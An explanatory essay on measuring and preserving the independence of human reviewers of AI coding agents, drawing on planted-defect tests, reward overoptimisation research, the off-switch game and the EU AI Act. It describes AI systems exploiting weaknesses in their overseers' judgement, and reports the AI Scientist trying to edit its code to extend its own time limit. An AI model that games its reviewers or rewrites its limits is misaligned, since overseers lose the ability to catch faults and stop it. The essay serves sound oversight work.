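An absorbed overseer's verdicts depend on what the AI does to win approval, and no longer on the quality of the outcome. A company can test a code reviewer for this by making the AI's code better or worse while keeping the presentation the same, and then changing the presentation while keeping the code the same. Verdicts that change more with the presentation than with the code suggest that the reviewer no longer checks independently.

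### Changing the code and the presentation separately

Suppose the company takes several code changes and prepares four versions of each, pairing either sound or flawed code with either a plain or a confident summary. Each reviewer sees only one version of any change. The approval rates below are invented.

| Version | Independent reviewer approves | Absorbed reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Sound code, plain summary | 93% | 60% |
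| Sound code, confident summary | 95% | 95% |
| Flawed code, plain summary | 18% | 45% |
| Flawed code, confident summary | 22% | 90% |

Sound code raises the independent reviewer's approval rate by an average of 74 percentage points and the absorbed reviewer's by 10. A confident summary raises the independent reviewer's rate by 3 points and the absorbed reviewer's by 40. Both reviewers approve 95 per cent of sound changes with confident summaries. If a good agent nearly always produces such changes, the two reviewers' everyday records will look the same. The difference shows up in versions of the changes that the agent seldom produces, so the company has to create those versions itself.

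A reviewer who approved everything would show neither effect, and so would not count as absorbed.

The two summaries must contain the same information. If the fact that nobody tested fractions of a penny appears only in the plain one, a careful reviewer should treat them differently. The company should therefore vary only things like tone, length and layout.

A test of whether an overseer still checks independently should record the overseer's verdicts as well as their confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, varied how an AI agent's work appeared to the people checking it. An interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

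A company may be able to take some of the flawed versions from its own code history. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on 265 code changes that introduced a flaw, each paired with a fixed version. A company could build similar pairs, give both versions the same summary, and show them to people. One AI reviewer in the paper, Grok 4.6, found the flaw in 207 of the 265 changes, yet it reported only 4 per cent fewer problems in the fixed versions. The number of objections would therefore have been a poor guide to whether the code was flawed, so a trial with people should also record whether the reviewer objected to the actual flaw.

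### Planting known errors

A simpler procedure measures only how the reviewer responds to quality. The company slips known defects into the reviewer's normal work and counts how many the reviewer catches. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* for companies that build the most advanced AI. They would measure the share of planted flaws that get past both automatic monitors and human reviewers. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but they know of no comparable published test of human reviewers.

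Airports have tested X-ray screeners this way for years. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system shows whether it was a projection. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The machines were set to add an item to about 3 per cent of bags.

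Buser and colleagues wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences and not luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the individual. A standard formula, which fitted their data well, predicts what happens when a test becomes k times longer:

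new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If 100 images give an r of 0.7, 400 give about 0.9. If 3 per cent of code changes contain planted defects, a reviewer who reads 40 changes a day would need about four months to see 100 defects. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff review about 50 records of AI activity a week. At the same planting rate, the whole team would need more than a year to see 100.

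The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who did better on projected images were more likely to find these too, so the projections measured a real ability. But screeners found the real items in only 79 per cent of tests, a lower rate than for projected ones. Some projections look artificial, and screeners see the same pictures repeatedly. Average detection of projected items rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity. As more scores approached the maximum, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189.

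A software company should therefore replace its planted defects regularly and expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of real defects than of planted ones. It also has to include omissions among the planted defects. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every reviewer missed the same seven, all of them omissions. In code, an omission might be a missing check for negative amounts, which no highlighted line on the review screen would reveal.

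A test of whether an overseer checks independently is too easy if its defects trigger a warning. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced flawed code. People readily identified flaws that made the automatic checks fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed the flaw and felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the flaw but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, the researchers also heard that people could keep prompting and approving without thinking about the content. Logs of frequent prompts and approvals are therefore weak evidence that an overseer is checking carefully.

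The company must also include sound changes in the test, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every defect. The airport study had no usable data on false alarms, and Litvak did not measure them. The main drawback is the work of writing believable defects and removing them before release. The company should keep the reviewer's verdicts from this test out of the training data, or the agent's successor will learn from faults that the agent never made.

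### Asking somebody else

In a blind second review, another person judges the same change without seeing the first verdict. This uses real work, but it doubles the reading time for every change in the sample. It also lets us estimate how many faults both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 faults, the second finds 25, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the faults that the first one found, so if they work independently, the second probably found about half of all the faults, which makes the total about 50. Together they found 35, so both missed about 15.

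This estimate is too low if both people learned what good code looks like from the same agent, because they then miss the same faults. Suppose 18 of the faults they found are the same. The calculation now gives a total of about 28, of which the pair have found 27, so the code seems almost free of hidden faults.

A company can test whether its code reviewer still checks an AI's work independently by bringing in an outside evaluator who has not worked with the AI and whose verdicts never train or select it. Such an evaluator is less likely to share the reviewer's blind spots. The company can mix code from before and after a round of training, remove the dates, and compare the evaluator's approval rates for the two periods with the reviewer's. If only the reviewer's rate has risen, something other than quality may be raising it. Outside evaluators are expensive because they have to learn the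 product, and they may reject an odd-looking line that the company has good reason to keep.

Outside evaluators can be misled too. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators played no part in rewarding the AI during its training, yet after that training they accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence on the questions about long passages. Critics found faults in the experiment that make the size of the effect uncertain, but a company should still give outside evaluators enough time and information to check for themselves.

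A company with two coding agents can also swap the agents' reviewers for a week or two. If each group misses more defects in the code of the agent it normally reviews than in the other agent's code, familiarity with that agent is a better explanation than general tiredness or lack of skill, which should affect both kinds of code. The reviewers will be slow at first, and they may start to adapt to the new agent if the swap lasts too long. Swapping also can't detect a habit that both groups have picked up from their agents, such as accepting very long functions.

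### Waiting for the outcome

The code's performance after release is closest to what the company cares about. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies sample AI-generated work and record what human review each piece had, how much AI helped with that review, and which defects turned up. They would also record each defect's severity and whether people found it during review, after review, or after the work went into use. If a growing share of the defects turns up only after release, the review is probably catching less, even if the approval rate hasn't changed.

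These records arrive late. A rounding error might stay hidden until someone prepares the annual accounts, and by then the reviewer's habits may have changed again. The records also cover only approved changes, because rejected code never runs. Nobody learns whether a rejection was right unless the company tries some rejected code in a separate copy of the product.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

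Comparing a reviewer with an outside evaluator is one way to compare a proxy score, which training tries to raise, with a held-out score, which plays no part in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the two can diverge. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised a language model against these proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and later fell.

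One of their methods was to have the language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far this selection moved the model from its starting behaviour with a distance d. For large n, d² is about the natural logarithm of n, minus 1. The gold score followed this formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α describes how much selection helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit fades. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75.

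Ordinary random error in the proxy can't explain such a fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold score plus normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score would still raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy score. A fall requires either an unusual kind of noise or something that the proxy rewards and the gold standard doesn't. So random error may explain why an outside evaluator's approval rate levels off while the reviewer's rises, but a clear fall in the outside evaluator's rate is stronger evidence that the AI has learned to exploit a weakness in the reviewer's judgement.

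The pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and asked how far training should go with a given amount of data. The gain they could achieve grew roughly in proportion to

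√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is a limit on how far the model may move from its starting behaviour, in the same units as d². Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. More data raises the limit only slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by about 12 per cent.

All these experiments use another AI in place of people, and the gold standard never changes. A human reviewer's standard can drift, and if it does, collecting more of that reviewer's comparisons only measures the drifted standard more precisely. The reviewer's verdict is then itself a proxy, so the held-out score has to come from outside the reviewer's loop with the AI.

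### An invented case

At a hypothetical company, the approval rate for its agent's code rises from 80 to 95 per cent over a year. The company plants 100 defects, and its long-serving reviewers catch 40 of them. Reviewers who have never worked with the agent catch 68 of the same defects.

The gap is 28 percentage points. If each defect counts as a separate trial, the standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.68 × 0.32/100), or about 6.8 points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 15 to 41, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But that interval is too narrow if a few unusually good or bad reviewers produced much of the gap. For example, if each group has five people who judge 20 defects each, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens to about 5 to 51.

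The approval rate could have risen because the agent improved, because the reviewers checked less, or both. If the reviewers started out like the fresh ones, who rejected 68 per cent of flawed changes and approved 95 per cent of sound ones, then their overall approval rate of 80 per cent implies that about 76 in every 100 changes were sound. We also assume that reviewers who check less approve 99 per cent of sound changes.

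| Situation | Approval rate | Sound changes per 100 | Flawed changes approved per 100 | Planted defects caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 80% | 76 | 8 | 68 |
| Only the agent has changed | 95% | 100 | 0 | 68 |
| Only the reviewers have changed | 95% | 76 | 20 | 18 |
| Both have changed | 95% | 90 | 6 | 40 |

The approval rate can't distinguish the last three rows, but planting defects can, because it deliberately changes the quality of the code. The 40 catches fit the last row, where the agent produces 10 flawed changes in 100 instead of 24, but the number approved falls only from about 8 to about 6. Customers have benefited little from the agent's improvement because its reviewers now miss a larger share of the flaws.

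Harder work could have affected the approval rate over the year, but it can't explain the gap between the groups, because both saw the same defects. Fatigue is one of several explanations that remain. The long-serving reviewers may have met the defects among forty other changes, while the fresh ones had few others to read. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a four-month field study in which screeners' detection rate fell during a session only when their workload was high. The company should therefore give both groups the same number of changes to read.

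A test for independent checking should also compare how long overseers spend on each change. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial summaries with planted wrong figures. It caught a third of them when it could look up one line of the accounts and all of them when it could look up nine. A capable checker can therefore miss most defects by looking in too few places, though this result isn't evidence about people.

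The fresh reviewers may also simply be readier to object. Buser uses signal detection theory to separate this readiness from the ability to tell good from bad. Its usual measure of ability is

d′ = z(share of flawed changes rejected) − z(share of sound changes rejected)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The fresh reviewers reject 68 per cent of flawed changes and 5 per cent of sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. The long-serving ones reject 40 per cent and 1 per cent, and their d′ is also about 2.1. By this measure the two groups are equally able, and the long-serving reviewers have only become more reluctant to object. Buser argues that another version of the measure suits X-ray images better. It puts the fresh reviewers ahead, by 1.8 to 1.4. Nobody has established which version suits code review, so the company shouldn't conclude from the catch rates alone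 that its reviewers have lost skill. Either way, more flawed code gets through.

The fresh reviewers may catch more defects partly because they are better programmers. To check, the company can test both groups on 100 defects in code from an agent that neither group knows. Suppose the long-serving reviewers catch 65 and the fresh reviewers catch 70. The gap is then 5 points, compared with 28 on the familiar agent's code. General skill can't easily explain this 23-point difference, which has an interval of about 4 to 42 points.

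Even this would not establish absorption, because the company has varied only the quality of the code, and the long-serving reviewers might have stopped paying attention to an agent they trust. The company could test them on similar defects with the agent's summaries rewritten in a plain style. If they now catch 60 out of 100, the agent's presentation was influencing their verdicts. If they still catch 40, inattention or a greater reluctance to object is the more likely explanation.

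### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

The causal test described earlier classifies a system as goal-directed or not. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how goal-directed a system is. Its measure is how much better an observer can predict the system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a certain goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by guessing at random.

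Their example is a mouse that can see cheese on its left or right and goes one way or the other. If p is the chance that it goes towards the cheese, its score is

ln 2 + p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, so an analyst has to check separately whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

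The same formula works for the two reviewers at the start of this section, if the four versions of the code are equally common. Of the independent reviewer's verdicts, 87 per cent fit the goal of approving only sound code, which gives a score of 0.31, and about half fit the goal of approving only confident summaries, which gives a score of almost 0. The absorbed reviewer's verdicts score almost 0 for sound code and 0.08 for confident summaries. The measure can distinguish these goals because the test includes flawed code with confident summaries and sound code with plain ones. It would often fail to distinguish them in everyday records, where most code is sound and most summaries are confident.

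MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure only in small-scale experiments with formal decision problems and did not apply it to a person overseeing an AI.

### Measuring information across a group

Other researchers examine the information a group's members provide for signs that the group works as a unit. Suppose the code and the customer's contract each use one of two equally common rounding rules, and an invoice is correct only if the rules match. If the agent knows only the code's rule and the reviewer knows only the contract's, neither can tell alone whether the invoice is correct, but together they can. Information that only the combination provides is called synergy, while information that either party could provide alone is called redundancy.

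Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten AI agents. Each agent guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. One test calculates how well the group's current error predicts its later error, then subtracts how well each agent's own guess predicts it. A positive result means the group carries information that its members don't carry separately.

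Across 600 groups the evidence for synergy was strong, but only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed this test at the 5 per cent level, no more than chance would produce. The test may therefore be able to detect synergy across hundreds of groups but not in a single group, so a company that wants to assess one team of reviewers would need a more sensitive test.

The test also has a problem with pairs that agree too well. Suppose a reviewer and an agent always give the same verdict, and either one's verdict perfectly predicts the pair's next verdict, which is worth one bit. Although they act in complete unison, their score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because the test subtracts the same bit twice. For oversight, it is more useful to measure what the reviewer knows about the code that the agent doesn't. A later section on responsibility uses a related measure, the human share of an outcome in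 bits.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, apply these ideas to people working with an AI. They reinterpret an earlier study in which people answered questions alone and then with an AI's help. People did better with the AI even on questions it couldn't answer alone, which Riedl and Rosas take as evidence of synergy. But the people in the study were solving problems, not checking the AI's work, and only they adapted, whereas in a reward loop the AI adapts too. Riedl and Rosas note that parts that become too closely coupled can offer only redundant information, so synergy between a reviewer and an agent could fall as training brings their standards together.

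## How to keep oversight independent

Oversight is independent to the extent that the overseer's information, incentives and errors don't come from the system being overseen. A reviewer adds most to a coding agent's work by knowing things the agent doesn't and by making different mistakes. Training the agent on the reviewer's verdicts tends to reduce both advantages, so a company that wants to keep them has to plan for that effect.

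A reviewer's incentives, information or standards can each undermine independence even when the other two are sound. A reviewer whose bonus depends on how many changes get released has a reason to approve them, however well they know the code. A reviewer without that bonus still has no information of their own if they read only the agent's summary. And a conscientious reviewer with full access to the code and the customer's contract may still miss the agent's usual mistakes, because they learned what normal code looks like from its work.

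A company can arrange information and incentives directly, by deciding who writes the tests and who sets the bonuses. It can't arrange for people to make different errors and can only measure whether they do.

### What correlated errors cost

Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 1 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

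p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share that each misses. With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 per cent. More than five times as many faults reach customers, although each check is as good as before. With independent errors, the second check catches 90 per cent of what gets past the first. With a correlation of 0.5, it catches 45 per cent.

The planted defects described in the previous section can be used to estimate ρ. Suppose the agent reviews its own code and misses 10 of 100 defects, the human reviewer also misses 10, and they have 4 misses in common. The correlation between their misses is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09, or about a third. Testing the two checks separately would give two scores of 90 per cent and would not reveal the overlap. The estimate is rough, since one more shared miss would raise it by 0.11.

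A correlation doesn't prove that the agent has influenced the reviewer, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose one fault in ten is so obscure that any checker misses it 74 per cent of the time, and checkers miss the rest only 3 per cent of the time. Each checker then misses about 10 per cent of all faults, and any two checkers both miss about 5.5 per cent, even if neither has influenced the other. The company should work out the same correlation for reviewers who are new to the agent. If theirs is just as high, hard faults are the more likely explanation. If it is much lower, working with the agent has probably made the regular reviewers miss what the agent misses.

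### Groups that agree too early

Overseers can also lose their independence from each other, before any training. Hutchins, who studied the ship's navigators, built a computer simulation of how a group interprets a situation. Each member is a small network of hypotheses. In *Interpretation formation as Constraint Satisfaction*, a 2020 repost of passages from *Cognition in the Wild*, he explains that some hypotheses support each other, some exclude each other, and evidence makes some more likely. For example, if an invoice total is wrong, "the code rounds too early" fits with "the error is a penny or two" but not with "the tax rate is wrong". The network adjusts the strength of each hypothesis until the hypotheses fit each other and the evidence as well as possible. Even a single network has a confirmation bias, because hypotheses that fit its first interpretation strengthen each other.

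Hutchins then let the networks influence each other, and restarted the group several times with more "persuasive" members. According to *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence*, another repost from the book, the networks quickly settled in groups on one interpretation or another, and then responded only a little to further evidence. Smart, Sycara and Richardson report in *Exploring the Dynamics of Collective Cognition Using a Computational Model* that when the networks could communicate from the start, the group usually showed a more extreme confirmation bias than isolated networks did. Each network had to fit the others' interpretations as well as the evidence.

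A later simulation by Smart and Shadbolt (2012), in *Dynamics of Team Sensemaking*, helps to show why. Four agents must decide whether an animal is a cat or a bird. Their evidence totals 1.7 for fur and meowing and 0.7 for feathers, but every agent starts by expecting a bird, with a strength of 0.5. The model passes on half the strength of each belief. If the agents talk before any of them has inferred a cat from the fur, each receives 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 in favour of "bird" from the other three and nothing directly in favour of "cat". Each agent has received the same shared expectation three times, as if from three witnesses. Smart and Shadbolt conclude that hasty sharing may lead agents to give too much weight to information that fits what they already believe. Three reviewers who have all read an AI agent's confident summary and then discuss the change could make the same mistake.

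Dense communication does harm when what people share is mostly a common starting assumption, but it is good at adding up evidence they have already gathered separately. In *Studying the Impact of Minority Views in a Computational Model*, Smart gave 5 of 20 agents evidence for a cat and the other 15 evidence for a bird. When all the evidence was weak, totalling 0.5 for a cat and 1.5 for a bird, the minority had less influence in a fully connected network, where every agent could talk to every other, than in sparser ones. When the minority's evidence was five times as strong as the majority's, totalling 2.5 for a cat and 1.5 for a bird, only the fully connected group adopted the minority's view. In both cases, that group favoured the option with more total evidence.

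In other models, a moderate amount of communication works best, but the amount differs between models. Gavetti and Warglien (2015), in *A Model of Collective Interpretation*, find that paying attention to colleagues improves a group's interpretations up to a point, after which pressure to conform makes them worse. Groups need to pay more attention to colleagues when a situation is new and less when it is ambiguous. *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026) finds that moderate stubbornness helps a group because its members try more options before agreeing, while too much keeps them attached to bad options. However, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, show that earlier findings in favour of less connected groups don't hold when the models' settings change.

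All of these are simulations of very simple agents, but Hutchins cites one experiment with people. Witnesses to a staged or real crime who described the suspect together gave more complete descriptions than individual witnesses did, but included significantly more wrong and stereotyped details.

A company can have its reviewers record their verdicts separately and discuss them afterwards, so it doesn't need to settle how much they should talk. The discussion matters too. In *Communications' Role in Hierarchy*, also from the book, Hutchins mentions a ship collision in which somebody in the group had interpreted the situation correctly, but the person in charge never heard about it. In one arrangement he simulated, a single decision-maker hears from all the others, who don't hear from each other, and follows the weight of their separate judgements. A lead reviewer who collects written verdicts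 before any meeting would have much the same role.

### Why an AI would accept correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the value of an independent overseer to the AI, rather than to the company as discussed so far. In the game, an AI wants to do whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Acting at once includes disabling the off switch or bypassing the human in any other way.

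Suppose the coding agent has written a change that has a 60 per cent chance of benefiting customers by 10 and a 40 per cent chance of harming them by 10 (these figures are invented). Releasing it without asking the reviewer is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and dropping it is worth 0. The value of asking depends on the reviewer.

| Reviewer | Approves good changes | Approves harmful changes | Value of asking | Compared with releasing at once |
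|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 6.0 | 4.0 better |
| As in the earlier illustration | 95% | 20% | 4.9 | 2.9 better |
| Approves four in five at random | 80% | 80% | 1.6 | 0.4 worse |
| Approves whatever the agent presents | 100% | 100% | 2.0 | No difference |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the change could either help or harm. This is because the human's decision gives the AI information it lacks. If the reviewer rejects the change, that is good evidence that it would have done harm, so an AI that cares about customers is better off for having asked.

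Real people make mistakes, and the authors illustrate the problem with a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. For an AI whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive

advantage of asking = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average slope of the human's approval, or how much more likely approval becomes as the action gets better. C is the chance that the human overrules what the AI would have done. The first term grows with the AI's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the action's value. The second term is what the AI would lose if the human overruled it at random. An AI that is certain of the value has a σ of 0, so it gains nothing from asking and loses whenever the human makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*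 (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a version in which the human first sends the AI a message about their preferences. In that version, an AI with an imperfect human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Asking the reviewer has no advantage if their verdict only repeats what the AI has led them to think. In the last row of the table, S and C are both 0, so asking gains nothing, and any delay would make it worse than releasing the change at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point about a human whose choice is random and unrelated to the action's value. Applying it to an absorbed overseer is an inference, but the same reasoning holds.

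A reviewer can usually be right and still not provide an independent check. Suppose the agent writes "this is safe" only when its own estimate is favourable, and the reviewer approves exactly those changes. The approved code is then usually good, and the company's records look healthy. But the agent learns nothing from the verdict, because it already knew its own estimate. A verdict is useful as a correction only if it depends on the quality of the code in a way that the agent's own knowledge doesn't already cover.

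The game doesn't predict what a real coding agent will do. It assumes that the AI pursues the human's interests. Training on verdicts may instead produce an AI that pursues approval and submits every change, however uninformative the reviewer is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that the AI can't always trust the human to be rational. The game also has only one round, and the human is the AI's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. A software agent has such a source if it can watch how released code performs.

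Designers also can't simply make the AI as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, too much uncertainty made the AI less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose between. For these reasons, a company shouldn't rely on the AI's incentives to keep the reviewer in control, and needs limits that hold whatever the AI estimates.

### Design choices and their costs

The most direct protection is to keep some verdicts out of training. Eight of the company's ten reviewers could supply training data while the other two only decide what to release. Losing the two reviewers' data needn't matter much, because by the formula of Aouad and colleagues, going from 10,000 comparisons to 8,000 would lower the achievable gain by only about 1 per cent. But managers could easily break the rule by accident. If they choose between two successors based on which one the two reviewers approve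 more often, they are using those verdicts to select the AI. The two reviewers also read the agent's code every day, so their standards can still drift.

Rotating reviewers limits how long each person is exposed to one agent. The drift in Glickman and Sharot's experiments is a reason to try rotation, but it doesn't show how often a code reviewer should move. The drawback, as with outside evaluators, is that new reviewers have to learn the product. Moving a reviewer between two agents built on the same model may not help much, because both may write in the same style.

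Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer guards against automation bias, because it preserves an opinion the answer can't have influenced. A code reviewer can't judge a change before seeing it, but can first write down what it should do and which cases it must handle, then read the code, and only then read the agent's summary. If this adds two minutes to a ten-minute review, the same people will complete a sixth fewer reviews, so the company could reserve the procedure for payments and security. Passi and Singh argue that oversight needs such deliberate points of friction, while companies usually market agents as involving little friction. The procedure doesn't prevent drift, which affects people's first answers too.

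Giving reviewers different information often protects more than adding a second reviewer. In Hutchins's simulation, networks that don't communicate reach different interpretations if they have different background knowledge, evidence or starting expectations. Two reviewers with the same training who read the same summary differ in none of these. The company could give one of them the code and the other the customer's contract, and have somebody who hasn't seen the code write the tests. This costs more than letting the agent write them. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents secure the right to see the records of any incident and to get an independent review, because a user usually sees only what the product displays.

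Somebody needs the authority to stop the work. Passi and Singh would make people responsible for oversight only if they also have the time, training, authority and expertise to act on what they find. Formal authority does little if the reviewer's manager counts every halted release as a delay, so the reviewer's pay and prospects should not depend on how much the agent ships. Paying for each fault found would create the opposite problem by rewarding the reviewer for objecting to sound code. Paying for correct verdicts, as Wen and colleagues did, avoids both problems, but their evaluators still accepted many wrong answers, because good incentives don't make up for missing information.

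An overseer's authority also depends on technical controls. Passi and Singh describe how the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system for automating research. Users could set a time limit on experiments, but when an experiment ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. A limit that the agent can rewrite works only while the agent leaves it alone. The company should enforce the stop through permissions that the agent can't change.

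### The case for merging on purpose

The more AI improves, the more an overseer loses by staying separate from it. A reviewer who refuses all help from AI may be fully independent but unable to understand a 4,000-line change. Some researchers therefore want to combine a person and several AI helpers into a stronger overseer.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out the best-known proposal, iterated amplification. Suppose the reviewer can't tell whether a large change to the payment system is correct. They break the question into smaller ones, such as which functions handle money and whether each rounds only once. Copies of the current AI answer these, and the reviewer combines the answers. The company then trains the next AI to give the combined answer directly. The reviewer works with copies of the improved AI on harder questions,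 and the cycle repeats. The overseer gets stronger along with the AI, and a person guides every round.

The first experiments used small algorithmic puzzles, which are much simpler than code review, and a program split up the questions instead of a person. The AI learned to solve the puzzles without seeing correct answers to the hard ones. This supports the idea that a team of weak helpers can teach a stronger AI, but it leaves open whether people can split up real questions well enough. Errors can also add up. If a review needs 20 answers and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, all 20 will be right in about 82 per cent of reviews. When the helpers are copies of one model, their errors probably aren't independent, so a second copy checking the first may make the same mistake and miss it.

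There is better evidence that AI help improves ordinary review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code written by ChatGPT. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. People had planted or already noticed the bugs in the test, so the experiment couldn't reveal bugs that both people and the model overlook.

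Gutoreva and colleagues, who want people and AI to form a single unit, go further and argue that AI influences what people notice before they begin to deliberate, at a level that conventional oversight can't reach. If they are right, telling a reviewer to be more critical won't restore independence, because the reviewer can't inspect the influence. This strengthens the case for having another reviewer who hasn't been exposed to it. Gutoreva and colleagues themselves ask for safeguards inside the unit, including requiring the AI to justify its claims, signal its uncertainty and draw on diverse sources.

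### AI judges that resemble what they judge

Many companies would rather add a second AI than a second person. Whether that helps depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found a large overlap. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options. Some of the excess presumably comes from wrong answers that would tempt anybody. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

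Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured models' similarity by how much their mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The researchers also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. In Litvak's 2026 test, every AI reviewer also missed the same seven planted errors. This shows a shared blind spot rather than favouritism, because those reviewers weren't checking the work of a similar AI.

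Choosing a judge from a different developer is therefore sensible but doesn't guarantee independence. The company should plant defects and measure how often the judge and its own agent miss the same ones, and repeat the test whenever either model changes. An AI judge with a moderate error rate and different blind spots can leave fewer faults undetected than a more accurate judge that tends to miss the same faults as the agent. If the agent's self-review misses 10 per cent of faults, a judge that independently misses 20 per cent leaves 2 per cent undetected. A judge that misses only 10 per cent, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the agent's, leaves 5.5 per cent.

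### What has to stay outside the pair

A reviewer and an AI can share most of the work of checking, as long as neither can influence a few things. One is a measure of quality that neither of them produces, such as whether invoices match the accounts. Another is the record of what the AI did, which the computer system should create automatically. An outside evaluator should also judge a sample of the changes.

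People outside the pair should also decide which verdicts go into the training data, what permissions the agent has, and whether to shut it down. If the reviewer and the agent could choose the verdicts, they could settle on a standard that suited them both without anyone else noticing. Keeping these decisions outside takes much less work than a second full review, because it needs only a small sample of changes and a few people with access. It also makes deliberate merging safer to try, because the company can compare the pair's approvals with what happens to customers and separate the reviewer from the agent if the approvals stop matching the outcomes.

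### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A tool that writes ordinary business software would not normally count as high-risk, so the rule probably doesn't cover the code reviewer in the example. It does cover someone who checks an AI's ranking of job applicants.

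The system must allow its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or to disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

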